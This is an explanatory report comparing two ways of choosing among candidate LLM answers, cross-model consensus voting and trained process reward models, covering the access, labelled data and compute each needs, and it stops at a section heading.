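# Choosing among AI answers by agreement across models or by trained step verifiers: what each needs in access, labels and compute

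## What are the two ways of choosing among candidate answers?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each token with some randomness. Given the same mathematics problem twice, it may reason differently and reach different answers. Many AI systems use this variation by generating several solutions to one problem, called the candidate pool, and returning one of them. The rule or model that picks the solution is called an answer selector. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, class such methods as inference scaling, which means using more computation when answering, without changing the model.

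Cross-model consensus has several independently trained models each solve the problem once, then picks the final answer that most of them reach, without considering the working. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a written solution, and a system that uses one returns the solution whose steps score best.

### Why the choice limits accuracy

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then N attempts include at least one correct solution with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows, even when p is tiny. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. Its generator (the model that writes the candidates, here a version of OpenAI's GPT-4) solved one trigonometry problem on about 0.1% of attempts. At that rate, a pool of 1,860 solutions, the number sampled per problem, has roughly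 an 84% chance of including a correct one, and would hold about two on average. The PRM ranked a correct solution first. The researchers chose this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show how rare correct solutions can be among the candidates a selector has to rank.

Choosing the best of N candidate answers is called best-of-N. Researchers measure how far a selector falls short by comparing it with an oracle, a hypothetical selector that picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. A real selector's accuracy is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, multiplied by the share of those problems on which the selector picks a correct one. The first share is the oracle's accuracy, which *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports as Pass@N. Sampling more candidates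 raises the first share but can lower the second, because a larger pool also contains more wrong solutions that look right.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compares the two selectors directly, using twelve candidate answers per problem. At least one candidate was correct for 98.6% of one set of competition problems (MATH-500) but for only 43.3% of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and no selector could have exceeded those rates. Liu argues that with enough samples a correct answer "almost always appears somewhere in the pool", so the bottleneck moves from generating answers to choosing among them. This is too strong for hard problems, at least at the pool size the study used.

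### Choosing by agreement

Self-consistency, the simplest form of agreement, takes a majority vote over repeated samples from one model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sample a set of solutions and return the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They reason that many routes lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. But a model may misread a problem the same way on most attempts, and the vote then returns a wrong answer.

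Cross-model consensus takes its votes from different models instead. Liu's rule for choosing from a pool runs as follows.

1. A generator writes the candidate pool.
2. Each member of the panel (the set of models whose agreement counts) solves the problem once. It sees neither the candidates nor the other members' work.
3. The system extracts every final answer and groups the equivalent ones, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. For multiple choice it compares letters.
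4. Each candidate scores one point for every panel member whose answer matches its own.
5. The candidate with the most points wins. A tie goes to the answer most frequent in the pool and, if that does not settle it, to the earliest sample.

In the main experiments, the generator was Qwen3-235B and the panel consisted of DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The description of the set-up also counts the generator as a fourth panel member, but according to an appendix, only the other three vote when the system chooses from a pool, and the generator affects the result only through the tie-break.

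Three voters can easily give three different answers, in which case the matching candidate whose answer is most frequent in the pool wins. If the panel's most common answer is missing from the pool, its votes don't count and the candidate with the next most votes wins. If no panel answer matches any candidate, every candidate scores zero and the rule becomes plain self-consistency. Consensus over a fixed pool is thus partly a within-model vote, though Liu found that removing the frequency tie-break changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

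A system can also drop the pool and have the panel answer directly, returning the answer most members gave. This is a different task because the panel can supply answers the generator never found, while a selector working on a fixed pool cannot beat the oracle for that pool. On the 2024 AIME, the oracle scored 56.7%, and a four-model panel answering directly, with the generator as a full voting member, scored 70.0%. Some of that accuracy comes from solving the problems better rather than from choosing better among answers, so only the fixed pool gives a fair comparison with a PRM.

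The word "jury" can also cause confusion, because Pat Verga and colleagues used it in 2024 for a group of models they proposed as a replacement for a single AI judge. Those models read a finished answer and grade it. The models in Liu's panel instead solve the problem themselves, and the system infers a candidate's quality from whether they reach the same answer.

### Choosing by step scores

A PRM scores one candidate at a time. *TrajSelector* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the system splits each solution into steps, gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and combines the step scores into one score for the whole solution. It then returns the candidate with the highest score. *VersaPRM* (2025) likewise describes a PRM as taking a solution with k steps and returning k scores. Splitting is easy if the generator marks where each step begins. Lightman and colleagues trained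 their generator to put each step on a new line, and their PRM then scored all the steps in a single pass.

Combining the scores is less innocent than it looks. There are three common rules:

- **Minimum:** the solution is worth as much as its weakest step.
- **Product:** multiply all the step scores together.
- **Last score:** keep the score of the final step and ignore the others.

*VersaPRM* also tries the average. The product is the easiest to interpret. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps were, the product is the probability that every step is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues define their solution score. They acknowledge that this score is biased against long solutions. Twenty steps scored at 0.98 each give a product of 0.67, although no single step looks doubtful. The minimum does not compound small doubts, but it ignores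 how many steps are doubtful.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean, which depends on how the PRM was trained. Some developers train PRMs on rollouts, which are completions generated from a partial solution to see how often they reach the right answer. Each step's score is then a forecast of success from that point. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that these forecasts depend on one another, so multiplying them makes no sense. Taking the lowest score is no better, since a sound early step can score badly because most continuations from it go wrong. The last score covers the whole solution. In the paper's experiments, using the last score worked clearly better for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judgements by people or another language model.

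A step's score can have a third meaning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained their PRM to predict, after each step, whether all the steps so far were correct. The last score therefore already covers the entire solution, and multiplying the scores would count doubt about an early step repeatedly.

Papers still combine step scores in different ways. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for PRMs that give other kinds of numerical score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last score. So does *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), after a trial in which the last score did marginally better than the product. Liu uses the minimum for the two PRMs in the comparison. The choice often makes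 little difference. With 1,860 candidates per problem, Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. But a PRM's accuracy is always measured with a particular combination rule, so the figure describes the two together.

The same comparisons also include two models related to the PRM, the outcome reward model and the generative verifier. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution and is usually trained on whether the final answer was right. A generative verifier writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a version that writes a rationale before judging each step.

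Step scores can also be combined with voting in a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of the candidates that give the same answer and selects the answer with the largest total. *SCAN* (2025) tests this with the minimum step score and with the last step score as each candidate's weight.

### A worked example

How many straight segments join pairs of points if six points lie on a circle? The answer is 15, because each of the six points joins to five others, and the product, 30, counts every segment twice. An easy mistake is to count the hexagon's six sides and six short diagonals but miss the three long diagonals through the middle, which gives 12.

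Suppose a generator writes five candidates, in the order below. All the scores are invented.

| Candidate | Working | Answer | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sides, short diagonals, total | 12 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| B | The same, in other words | 12 | 0.96, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| C | Sides, then "six diagonals" and total | 12 | 0.96, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
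| D | Five segments per point, 30 ends, halve | 15 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| E | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 new segments, then add | 15 | 0.92 six times | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

Self-consistency counts three votes for 12 and two for 15, and returns 12.

For consensus, suppose three panel members solve the problem and answer 15, 15 and 12. Candidates D and E score two points each, and A, B and C score one. D and E share the answer 15, so pool frequency cannot separate them, and the system returns D because it was sampled earlier. This result is not robust. If the panel had answered 15, 12 and 18, every candidate would have scored one point, and pool frequency would have broken the tie in favor of 12. If the panel had answered 18, 18 and 15, the system would have returned 15 because no candidate's answer was 18, while the same panel answering directly would have returned 18.

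The PRM also arrives at 15 under either rule, but the two rules select different candidates. The minimum selects E, which has no weak step. The product selects D, because E loses a little at each of its six steps. Both candidates are correct, so the difference is harmless here. If D is removed from the pool, the minimum still selects E and returns 15. The product then selects C, which is shorter, by 0.67 to 0.61 and returns the wrong answer, 12, even though the PRM scored every step of E higher than the mistaken step in C.

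The minimum ignores every step score except the lowest, so it would rank a solution scored 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 above one scored 0.60, 0.99, 0.99. The product would reverse that ranking (0.27 against 0.59). A vote over the full pool, weighted by minimum scores, gives 1.40 to answer 12 and 1.77 to answer 15.

### Where the methods came from

Voting among several learned models is much older than language models. In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers worked out that such an ensemble helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Trained selectors for language-model solutions followed in 2021, when Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier on final-answer correctness and used it to rank solutions to grade-school word problems.

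Wang and colleagues, at Google, introduced self-consistency in March 2022 as a way to get a similar benefit without a trained verifier. They called it a "self-ensemble" because all the votes come from a single model. They also tried a vote across three different models, which scored 33.3% on the same kind of word problems, against 74.4% for self-consistency with the strongest of the three. The comparison was uneven, since the vote across models used three answers and self-consistency used forty samples. Wang and colleagues attributed the lower score to the weaker models, which they said reduced the strongest model's performance.

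Process supervision, meaning training on feedback about each step, comes from a different line of research. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first full comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task. They were concerned partly with right answers reached by wrong reasoning. A student who copies such a solution learns the wrong thing, and neither a check on the final answer nor a vote will catch the error. On grade-school problems, they found similar final-answer error rates for the two kinds of feedback. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems, a stronger base model and about 800,000 step labels (marks showing whether a step is correct), and found that process supervision performed much better.

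Liu's July 2026 study revisits the cross-model vote that had failed in 2022, now with panels of strong models from different developers. Liu concedes that the vote still does not beat the best model on the panel when the members differ greatly in strength.

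## What must each selector be able to see and query?

Cross-model consensus uses only final answers, so it works with black-box access, where a customer can send a question and read the reply but cannot inspect the model's weights, probabilities or private reasoning. It does need several models and permission to send them all the same question. A PRM can work with a single generator, but it needs the generator's written working, and someone must run the PRM. That working has become harder to get because the large commercial providers now hide their models' reasoning.

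### What consensus needs from its panel

Liu gave every panel member the same prompt, which asked for numbered steps followed by a line beginning "FINAL ANSWER". Consensus used only that last line, and the numbered steps were for the PRMs in the comparison. A model can lose its vote if it solves the problem but doesn't mark its answer clearly, or if it runs out of tokens. OpenAI warns that a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in hidden text before replying) can reach its token limit before it writes anything visible, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when starting out.

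The panel members should come from different developers and be about equally strong. In Liu's programming test, the four members solved between 81.1% and 93.3% of the problems on their own, and their consensus solved 90.9%, fewer than the best member alone. When the panel answered the 2024 AIME directly, removing either Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 raised its accuracy from 70% to 77%. An extra voter can therefore lower accuracy, although the difference here was only two problems out of thirty.

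Four models need not mean four suppliers. Liu reached the whole panel through a hosted inference service, which runs models from different developers.

### Deciding when two answers are the same

To group matching answers, a vote needs an equivalence test. For mathematics, Liu used math_verify, a program that compares expressions symbolically and numerically.

Such a test can fail even on short answers. On six of the 198 questions Liu used from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all four models agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. In two of the six, the models were right and only the format differed. For example, the models answered "1, 2, and 4" where the reference had "1, 2, 4". In a third case, the models gave an energy of 1900 kJ per mole, and the reference gave 11.44 kJ per gram. Liu counts this as a real error but notes that the two figures describe the same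 quantity. Whether it is an error depends on which unit the question asked for.

Liu says that GPQA answers were compared by option letter, but these cases are hard to reconcile with that, because letters cannot differ in punctuation or units. At least some of the answers seem to have been compared as free text. That would help explain why all four models agreed on only 13.1% of GPQA questions, compared with 48% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options per question. If so, some of the apparent disagreement on GPQA was only in wording, and consensus might have done better there with a better equivalence test.

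### Comparing programs by what they do

Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so Liu compared programs by their outputs instead. For each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval+, the system ran every panel member's program on an average of 24.5 inputs from the benchmark's own test harness. It grouped the programs whose outputs were identical on every input, then picked one from the largest group. Liu used separate unit tests to check whether that program was correct.

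Agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.748, meaning that a randomly chosen correct result had about a 75% chance of showing more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. The panel was unanimous on 147 problems, and 95.2% of those programs passed, leaving seven failures. On the 17 problems where the panel split, 52.9% passed, leaving eight failures. A user who rejected every split result would still have accepted seven of the 15 faulty programs.

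The benchmark also made the job easier by supplying the inputs. For a new program, someone has to write or generate them, and programs that agree on a weak set of inputs may behave differently on others. The system must also run unchecked code, so it needs a sandbox (an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage). When a problem has several valid outputs, the comparison can treat correct programs as disagreeing. For example, two programs might find different shortest routes through a network, and both would be right, but they would count as disagreeing.

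### Comparing free text by meaning

For answers in ordinary prose, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of closeness. An embedding model turns each final answer into a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for texts of similar meaning. The method then has three steps:

1. Scale each answer's vector uᵢ to length 1.
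2. Compute a weighted center, c = Σ pᵢuᵢ, where the weights pᵢ add up to 1.
3. Return the answer whose vector is closest to the center, which means the one with the smallest ‖uᵢ − c‖.

Because all the vectors have the same length, this is the same as choosing the answer with the highest weighted average similarity to the whole set. Suppose two answers are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9, and a third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. With equal weights, and counting each answer's similarity of 1 to itself, the averages are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.47. One of the paraphrases is therefore chosen, whereas an exact-match vote would count them as three different answers.

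The weights can be equal, or they can depend on how often an answer appears or how similar it is to the others. These three versions work with black-box access. A fourth uses the probability that the generator assigned to each answer, so it needs access to those probabilities as well as the text.

In one GPQA example, six of ten samples gave the correct answer, γB, but no two expressed it identically. Some used different notation, and others included remarks such as "Wait, let me double-check". Exact matching produced a ten-way tie, while the radial score picked γB. Better answer extraction would have removed some of that variation, so careless parsing was partly responsible for the tie.

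The measured gains vary. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, the equal-weight version scored 25.0% on GPQA, against 17.4% for self-consistency. With a commercial model from Cohere, the average over four benchmarks rose only from 44.2% to 45.4%. All the answers in these tests came from sampling one model repeatedly or from copies of one model debating each other. Answers from a panel of different models would probably vary more in wording, giving the method more differences to correct for, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test such a panel.

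Two answers can also be close without being equivalent. "The pressure rises" and "the pressure falls" may have similar vectors, although at most one is right. The grading on GPQA has the same problem, because Nguyen and colleagues judged an answer correct if it shared enough words with the reference, and a wrong answer can share most of its words with a right one.

### What is lost when answers cannot be matched

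If no two answers match, Liu's rule has no agreement to count, so it goes through both tie-breaks and returns the earliest sample. That sample is the generator's first attempt, which the user could have had without querying the panel.

An unreliable equivalence test also makes disagreement among the models a less useful warning. A split normally suggests that the problem is hard and that the system should decline to answer or ask for help, but with an unreliable test it may only mean that the models phrased the same answer differently.

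Voting on final answers can't identify a valid proof, because every attempt ends with the statement to be proved and so all the final answers match. Essays and plans may have no final answer to extract. A PRM can in principle still score the steps in these cases, if someone has trained one for that kind of writing.

### Consensus methods that need more than text

Some methods avoid the matching problem by asking how plausible each model finds a piece of text. Xu, Ren and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative Beam Search*, have several models write a solution together, one step at a time. In each round, the models propose 32 candidate next steps. Every model then computes the perplexity of every candidate, including those that other models wrote. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a step of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

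exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xⱼ | everything before xⱼ)).

A low perplexity means the model assigned the step a high probability. The system averages the perplexities over the models and over the steps written so far, then keeps the four partial solutions with the lowest average.

This counts as consensus because all the models contribute to the score, but it needs much deeper access than a vote. Each model must report the probability of every token in a text it did not write, so a service that gives probabilities only for its own output is not enough. Xu and colleagues used four open-weight models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hosted reasoning models may not report probabilities. In 2025, Microsoft listed token probabilities as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models on its Azure cloud service, such as o3 and o4-mini.

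The extra access improved the results. When a single model wrote all the steps, switching from that model's own perplexity to the average across four models raised accuracy from 69.1% to 75.0% on grade-school problems and from 40.6% to 43.6% on competition problems.

### What a PRM must read and who must run it

A PRM scores individual steps, so the system has to know where each one ends. Liu's two Qwen PRMs, for example, give a probability at each separator between steps. If the generator doesn't mark where steps end, the user needs a rule for splitting the answer into steps.

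How such a rule splits a solution into steps depends on how the generator lays out its work. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) applied one set of splitting rules to solutions from a small Qwen mathematics model. The solutions averaged 8.4 steps on competition problems but only 4.6 on OlympiadBench, which has harder problems. The amount of reasoning in a step therefore varies, and a PRM may have to judge much more text at once in one solution than in another.

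The PRM can come from a different developer than the generator, and it doesn't need access to the generator's weights. Liu ran PRMs with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on a single machine with several GPUs. A user without such hardware needs a service that accepts a solution and returns step scores. The user also needs a PRM suited to the subject. Xu and colleagues did not test PRM-based methods on their four logic and commonsense benchmarks because no suitable verifier was available.

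Using a PRM to guide a solution while the generator is still writing it requires more control over the generator. In Fadeeva and colleagues' method, the generator proposes a next step, the PRM estimates whether the step is correct, and a second model estimates whether the solution so far is likely to reach the right answer. The system accepts the step with a probability that rises with these scores, and allows up to five proposals before it must choose one. The generator must therefore be able to stop after each step and resume from a partial solution that the system supplies.

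Fadeeva and colleagues also tested ReProbe, a verifier that reads the generator's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while producing text). ReProbe is tiny compared with typical PRMs, at about 20 million parameters, but it works only with access to the generator's internals.

### What commercial APIs reveal

Most customers reach commercial models through an API, an interface that lets their software send questions and receive replies. The leading models reason in hidden text before writing a reply, and the three largest American providers all withhold the raw reasoning.

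OpenAI has offered a summary instead. Customers have to request it and may first have to verify their organization, according to OpenAI's June 2026 guide, *Reasoning models*. The later version of the guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, again states that the API does not return the reasoning text. Customers can receive it in encrypted form and send it back to continue a conversation, but they cannot read it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries.

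Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, also says that no setting returns the raw reasoning. On recent models, the reasoning field is empty by default. Customers can request a summary, but a different model writes it.

Similarly, Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the API for Gemini 3.5 outputs at most a summary of the model's reasoning, and only if the customer turns summaries on. A newer Japanese edition, *Gemini の思考*, says that developers' code must always handle reasoning blocks with an empty or missing summary.

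Access to models' reasoning has narrowed over time. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Later Claude models return no reasoning text by default.

None of this affects consensus, because the final answer is always in the visible reply. But a user who wants to apply an outside PRM to a commercial model has to find other text for it to score.

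A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning because it can leave out the step where the mistake happened, and in Anthropic's case the PRM would be scoring sentences that the generator never wrote. Summaries also sometimes fail to arrive. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported on OpenAI's developer forum that one summary setting had stopped returning anything. *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a post on a Google forum, describes a similar sudden loss. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply setting out OpenAI's internal position called the missing summaries "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the request let the model use tools. These individual complaints do not show how common the problem is, but a PRM that depends on summaries would have nothing to score when one was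 missing.

The user can instead ask for a worked solution in the visible reply, as Liu's prompt did, which gives a PRM steps to score. However, the model may write those steps after settling on an answer in its hidden reasoning, so they may not show how it reached that answer. Anthropic also warns that several recent models may refuse attempts to draw their internal reasoning into the reply. Asking for a worked solution is different from asking for private reasoning, but a newer Claude model might still refuse a request worded like Liu's, which told the models to "show your full reasoning".

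Turning off hidden reasoning would force a model to show all its work in its visible output, but many of the strongest models no longer allow this, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some smaller models still allow it, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but its highest effort settings.

The most dependable way to get raw reasoning is to use an open-weight generator. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models show their raw reasoning to anyone who runs them, but *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". Liu's generator, Qwen3-235B, is also open-weight and wrote its steps in the format the prompt requested, so the PRMs in that study had good input. Their results are weak evidence of how well a PRM would do with summaries from a closed model.

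Anyone who plans to train a PRM on a commercial model's output has to check whether the provider's terms of service allow it, because being able to see the output does not give a customer the right to train on it.

### Privacy, updates and offline use

Consensus sends each question, with any confidential material in it, to every panel member. If different companies host the members, the user needs a data agreement with each one. OpenAI's zero-data-retention arrangement for organizations, for example, covers only the OpenAI member of a panel. Using one hosting service can reduce the number of agreements. With a PRM on the user's own machine, the question goes only to the generator's provider, or to no outside company if the generator is local too.

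Providers can also update hosted models, and Liu cautions that exact outputs may shift when they do. For a panel, an update to any member can change how strong that member is and which mistakes it shares with the others, so the panel's measured accuracy may no longer hold. A locally hosted PRM stays fixed, but if the provider updates the generator, the new model may write in a style that the PRM handles less well.

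A site with no internet connection can use either selector if it runs open-weight models. Liu tested an open-weight version of the panel by removing Claude Sonnet 4.6, which left DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 to vote on Qwen3-235B's candidates. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.3% on the 2024 AIME, a difference of one problem, and rose from 35.9% to 36.9% on GPQA. With only two voters, the vote ties whenever they back different answers in the pool, so the generator's own most frequent answer decides more cases. Running three large models takes far more hardware than running one generator and a 7-billion-parameter PRM. A site that can run only one model cannot use cross-model consensus and must rely on self-consistency, unless it can also fit a small PRM.

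The table covers the main methods. "Hosts" lists what the user must run even when the other models are available through an API.

| Selector | Reads | Queries | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model consensus, short answers | Final answers | The generator for the pool, and each panel member once | A program that matches answers |
| Cross-model consensus, code | Program outputs on shared inputs | Each panel member once | A sandbox and a set of test inputs |
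| Radial consensus score | Final answers, as vectors | One generator, several times | A small embedding model |
| Collaborative Beam Search | Every model's token probabilities for every candidate step | All models, in every round | All the models, unless a service returns probabilities for supplied text |
| PRM choosing from a pool | The question and all written steps | One generator for the pool, and the PRM for each candidate | The PRM, unless a scoring service is available |
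| PRM guiding the generator (Fadeeva and colleagues) | Partial solutions | The generator and both scoring models, at every step | Both scoring models, and usually the generator |
| ReProbe | The generator's hidden states | One generator | The generator and a small verifier |

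## What labelled data does each selector need?

Training a PRM takes step labels, often hundreds of thousands. People first marked the steps by hand, but researchers have since replaced most of that work with computation. Cross-model consensus picks an answer without labels, but a user still needs problems with known answers to measure how often a particular panel of models is right.

### Step labels from people

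According to *ScalePRM*, the most widely used set of step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems, roughly eleven per solution. The raw collection had 1,085,590 labels, but the researchers left out those from quality checks and unfinished tasks.

PRM800K's annotators marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Steps that were correct and easy to verify were positive if they made progress and neutral if they didn't. All other steps were negative, including correct calculations that were too hard to check, so a negative label doesn't always mean a mathematical error. For about 95% of the data, annotators stopped at the first negative step, so the dataset has little information about later steps.

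Most wrong solutions are obviously wrong, and labelling them does little to improve a PRM. Lightman and colleagues therefore showed annotators solutions that their current PRM scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. They did this in ten rounds, retraining the PRM after each. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM standing in for the annotators, each label on solutions chosen this way improved the PRM as much as about 2.6 ordinary labels. Choosing solutions this way also skewed the human-labelled data towards wrong answers. Only 14% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, although 73% of the steps are correct.

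Even this method relied on known answers. The researchers needed these answers to find the wrong solutions, and they showed annotators the correct final answer, but not a worked solution, to help them clear up their own misunderstandings.

PRM800K's human labels have errors too. Annotators could join the main phase even if they disagreed with the researchers' labels up to 25% of the time on 30 test questions, though later checks removed people whose work got worse. All the solutions came from one generator based on GPT-4, so a PRM trained on PRM800K may be less reliable on solutions written in another style.

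### Labels from finishing the solution

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts. Their program cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model, called the completer, finish it N times. It then compares the final answers a₁ to a_N with the known correct answer a*. The step gets one of two kinds of label:

- **Soft label:** the share of rollouts that end correctly, (number of j with aⱼ = a*) / N.
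- **Hard label:** 1 if at least one rollout ends correctly, and 0 if none does.

If three of eight rollouts from a step reach the right answer, the step's soft label is 0.375 and its hard label is 1. This method assumes that a model can usually finish a sound partial solution correctly, while a mistake usually leads to a wrong answer. Peiyi Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems this way, with eight rollouts per step.

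Rollouts use a lot of computation. Suppose a solution has ten steps of equal length. A rollout from the end of step 1 writes the other nine steps, or 0.9 of a full solution. A rollout from the end of step 2 writes 0.8, and so on down to zero after step 10. One rollout from each step adds up to 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1 = 4.5 full solutions, and eight from each step add up to 36. In general, N rollouts from each of K equal steps add up to N(K − 1)/2 full solutions.

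Developers can avoid much of this work by looking only for the first mistake. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM, a method from 2024, does this with a binary search. It starts at a step near the middle of a wrong solution. If any rollout from that step reaches the right answer, the mistake should come later; if none does, it has probably already happened. Each test roughly halves the steps left to search, so a ten-step solution needs three or four tests instead of nine. In the example above, this reduces the generated text from 36 solution lengths to between about 8 and 21, depending on where the mistake is. However, one misleading test sends the search to the wrong half.

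All these versions need the correct final answer, because the program checks the rollouts against it. They therefore work only on problems whose answers someone already knows and a program can check.

### What rollout labels get wrong

A rollout tests whether the completer can still reach the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A bad step may get a good label because the completer repairs the mistake or reaches the right answer by luck. The completer may also fail to finish a sound solution because the problem is too hard for it, which gives a correct step a bad label.

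Peiyi Wang and colleagues marked 160 steps by hand to see how often this happens. With four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels matched their marks. More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, because they gave the completer more chances to recover from a wrong step. Suppose it recovers from a wrong step one time in ten. The chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds, so that the step is labelled correct, is 1 − 0.9^N. That is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. For a correct step from which the completer succeeds one time in ten, the chance of a wrong label falls from 66% to 43% to 19%. Extra rollouts therefore mislabel fewer correct steps but more wrong ones. Soft labels don't have this problem, and in the same test they moved closer to the human marks as N grew.

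The 86% figure is probably too high for new problems, because the test steps came from the training portion of a public benchmark and the completer had trained on an expanded version of that data. When Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained a completer without those questions, its labels were markedly worse.

The difficulty of the questions also affects how useful the labels are. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReARTeR*, used rollouts to train a PRM for questions that require looking up documents. Most questions got high scores and the difficult ones often got zero, so the PRM couldn't learn from either group which step had failed. Sun and colleagues dropped the questions that the model always got right. They tried a stronger model on those it always got wrong, and dropped the ones that model also failed.

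### Checking rollouts against a judge

A language model can also read a solution and label each step, as a human annotator would. The Qwen team at Alibaba compared the three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions with rollouts and again with a 72-billion-parameter judge, then trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K.

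The PRMs were tested on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. A PRM has to find that step or report that the whole solution is correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of its accuracy on solutions with a mistake (a) and its accuracy on solutions without one (b), so a PRM that marks every solution correct scores zero. The table's columns run from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (Omni-MATH).

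| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels gave the best result on grade-school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems. This fits the explanation above, since a completer that nearly always solves easy problems will fail mainly when a step is wrong, but on hard problems it also fails after correct steps. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on rollouts accepted only 54% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 95% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. Human labels gave the best average result with less than a third as many samples, but those samples came from different solutions, so this comparison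 is less controlled.

The team then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the mistake was. This left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this data did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter probably works for the same reason as cross-model consensus. A completer's lucky recovery and a judge's misreading are different kinds of error, so they will seldom point to the same wrong step. But both models came from the Qwen family, and the filter cannot remove a mistake they both make.

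On a larger set of 3 million samples, hard and soft labels did about equally well before filtering, but hard labels did much better than soft ones after filtering cut the set to 1.5 million. The team also tried requiring more of the eight rollouts to succeed before a step counted as correct, and results got worse as the requirement rose. Requiring a single success worked best for them, whereas Sun and colleagues required more than half.

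The team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The improvement is clearest on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, of which ProcessBench has 259 at the Omni-MATH level. The released PRM found the wrong step in 56.0% of them, compared with 28.2% for a PRM trained on PRM800K and 1.2% for one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. All three started from the same Qwen mathematics model. Rollout labels alone give a PRM little training signal that such a step is wrong, because the rollouts that follow it often end correctly.

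The source of the labels mattered much less for choosing answers. When the PRMs picked the best of eight candidates on seven benchmarks, average accuracy was 65.9% with rollout labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels. Peiyi Wang and colleagues compared their automatic labels with PRM800K only on choosing answers, which helps explain why they found their own better. Their dataset was also about four times as large and came from solutions more like the ones in their test. A developer who only wants a selector can therefore accept noisier labels than one who wants to know where a solution went wrong.

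### A few labels for a model that can already reason

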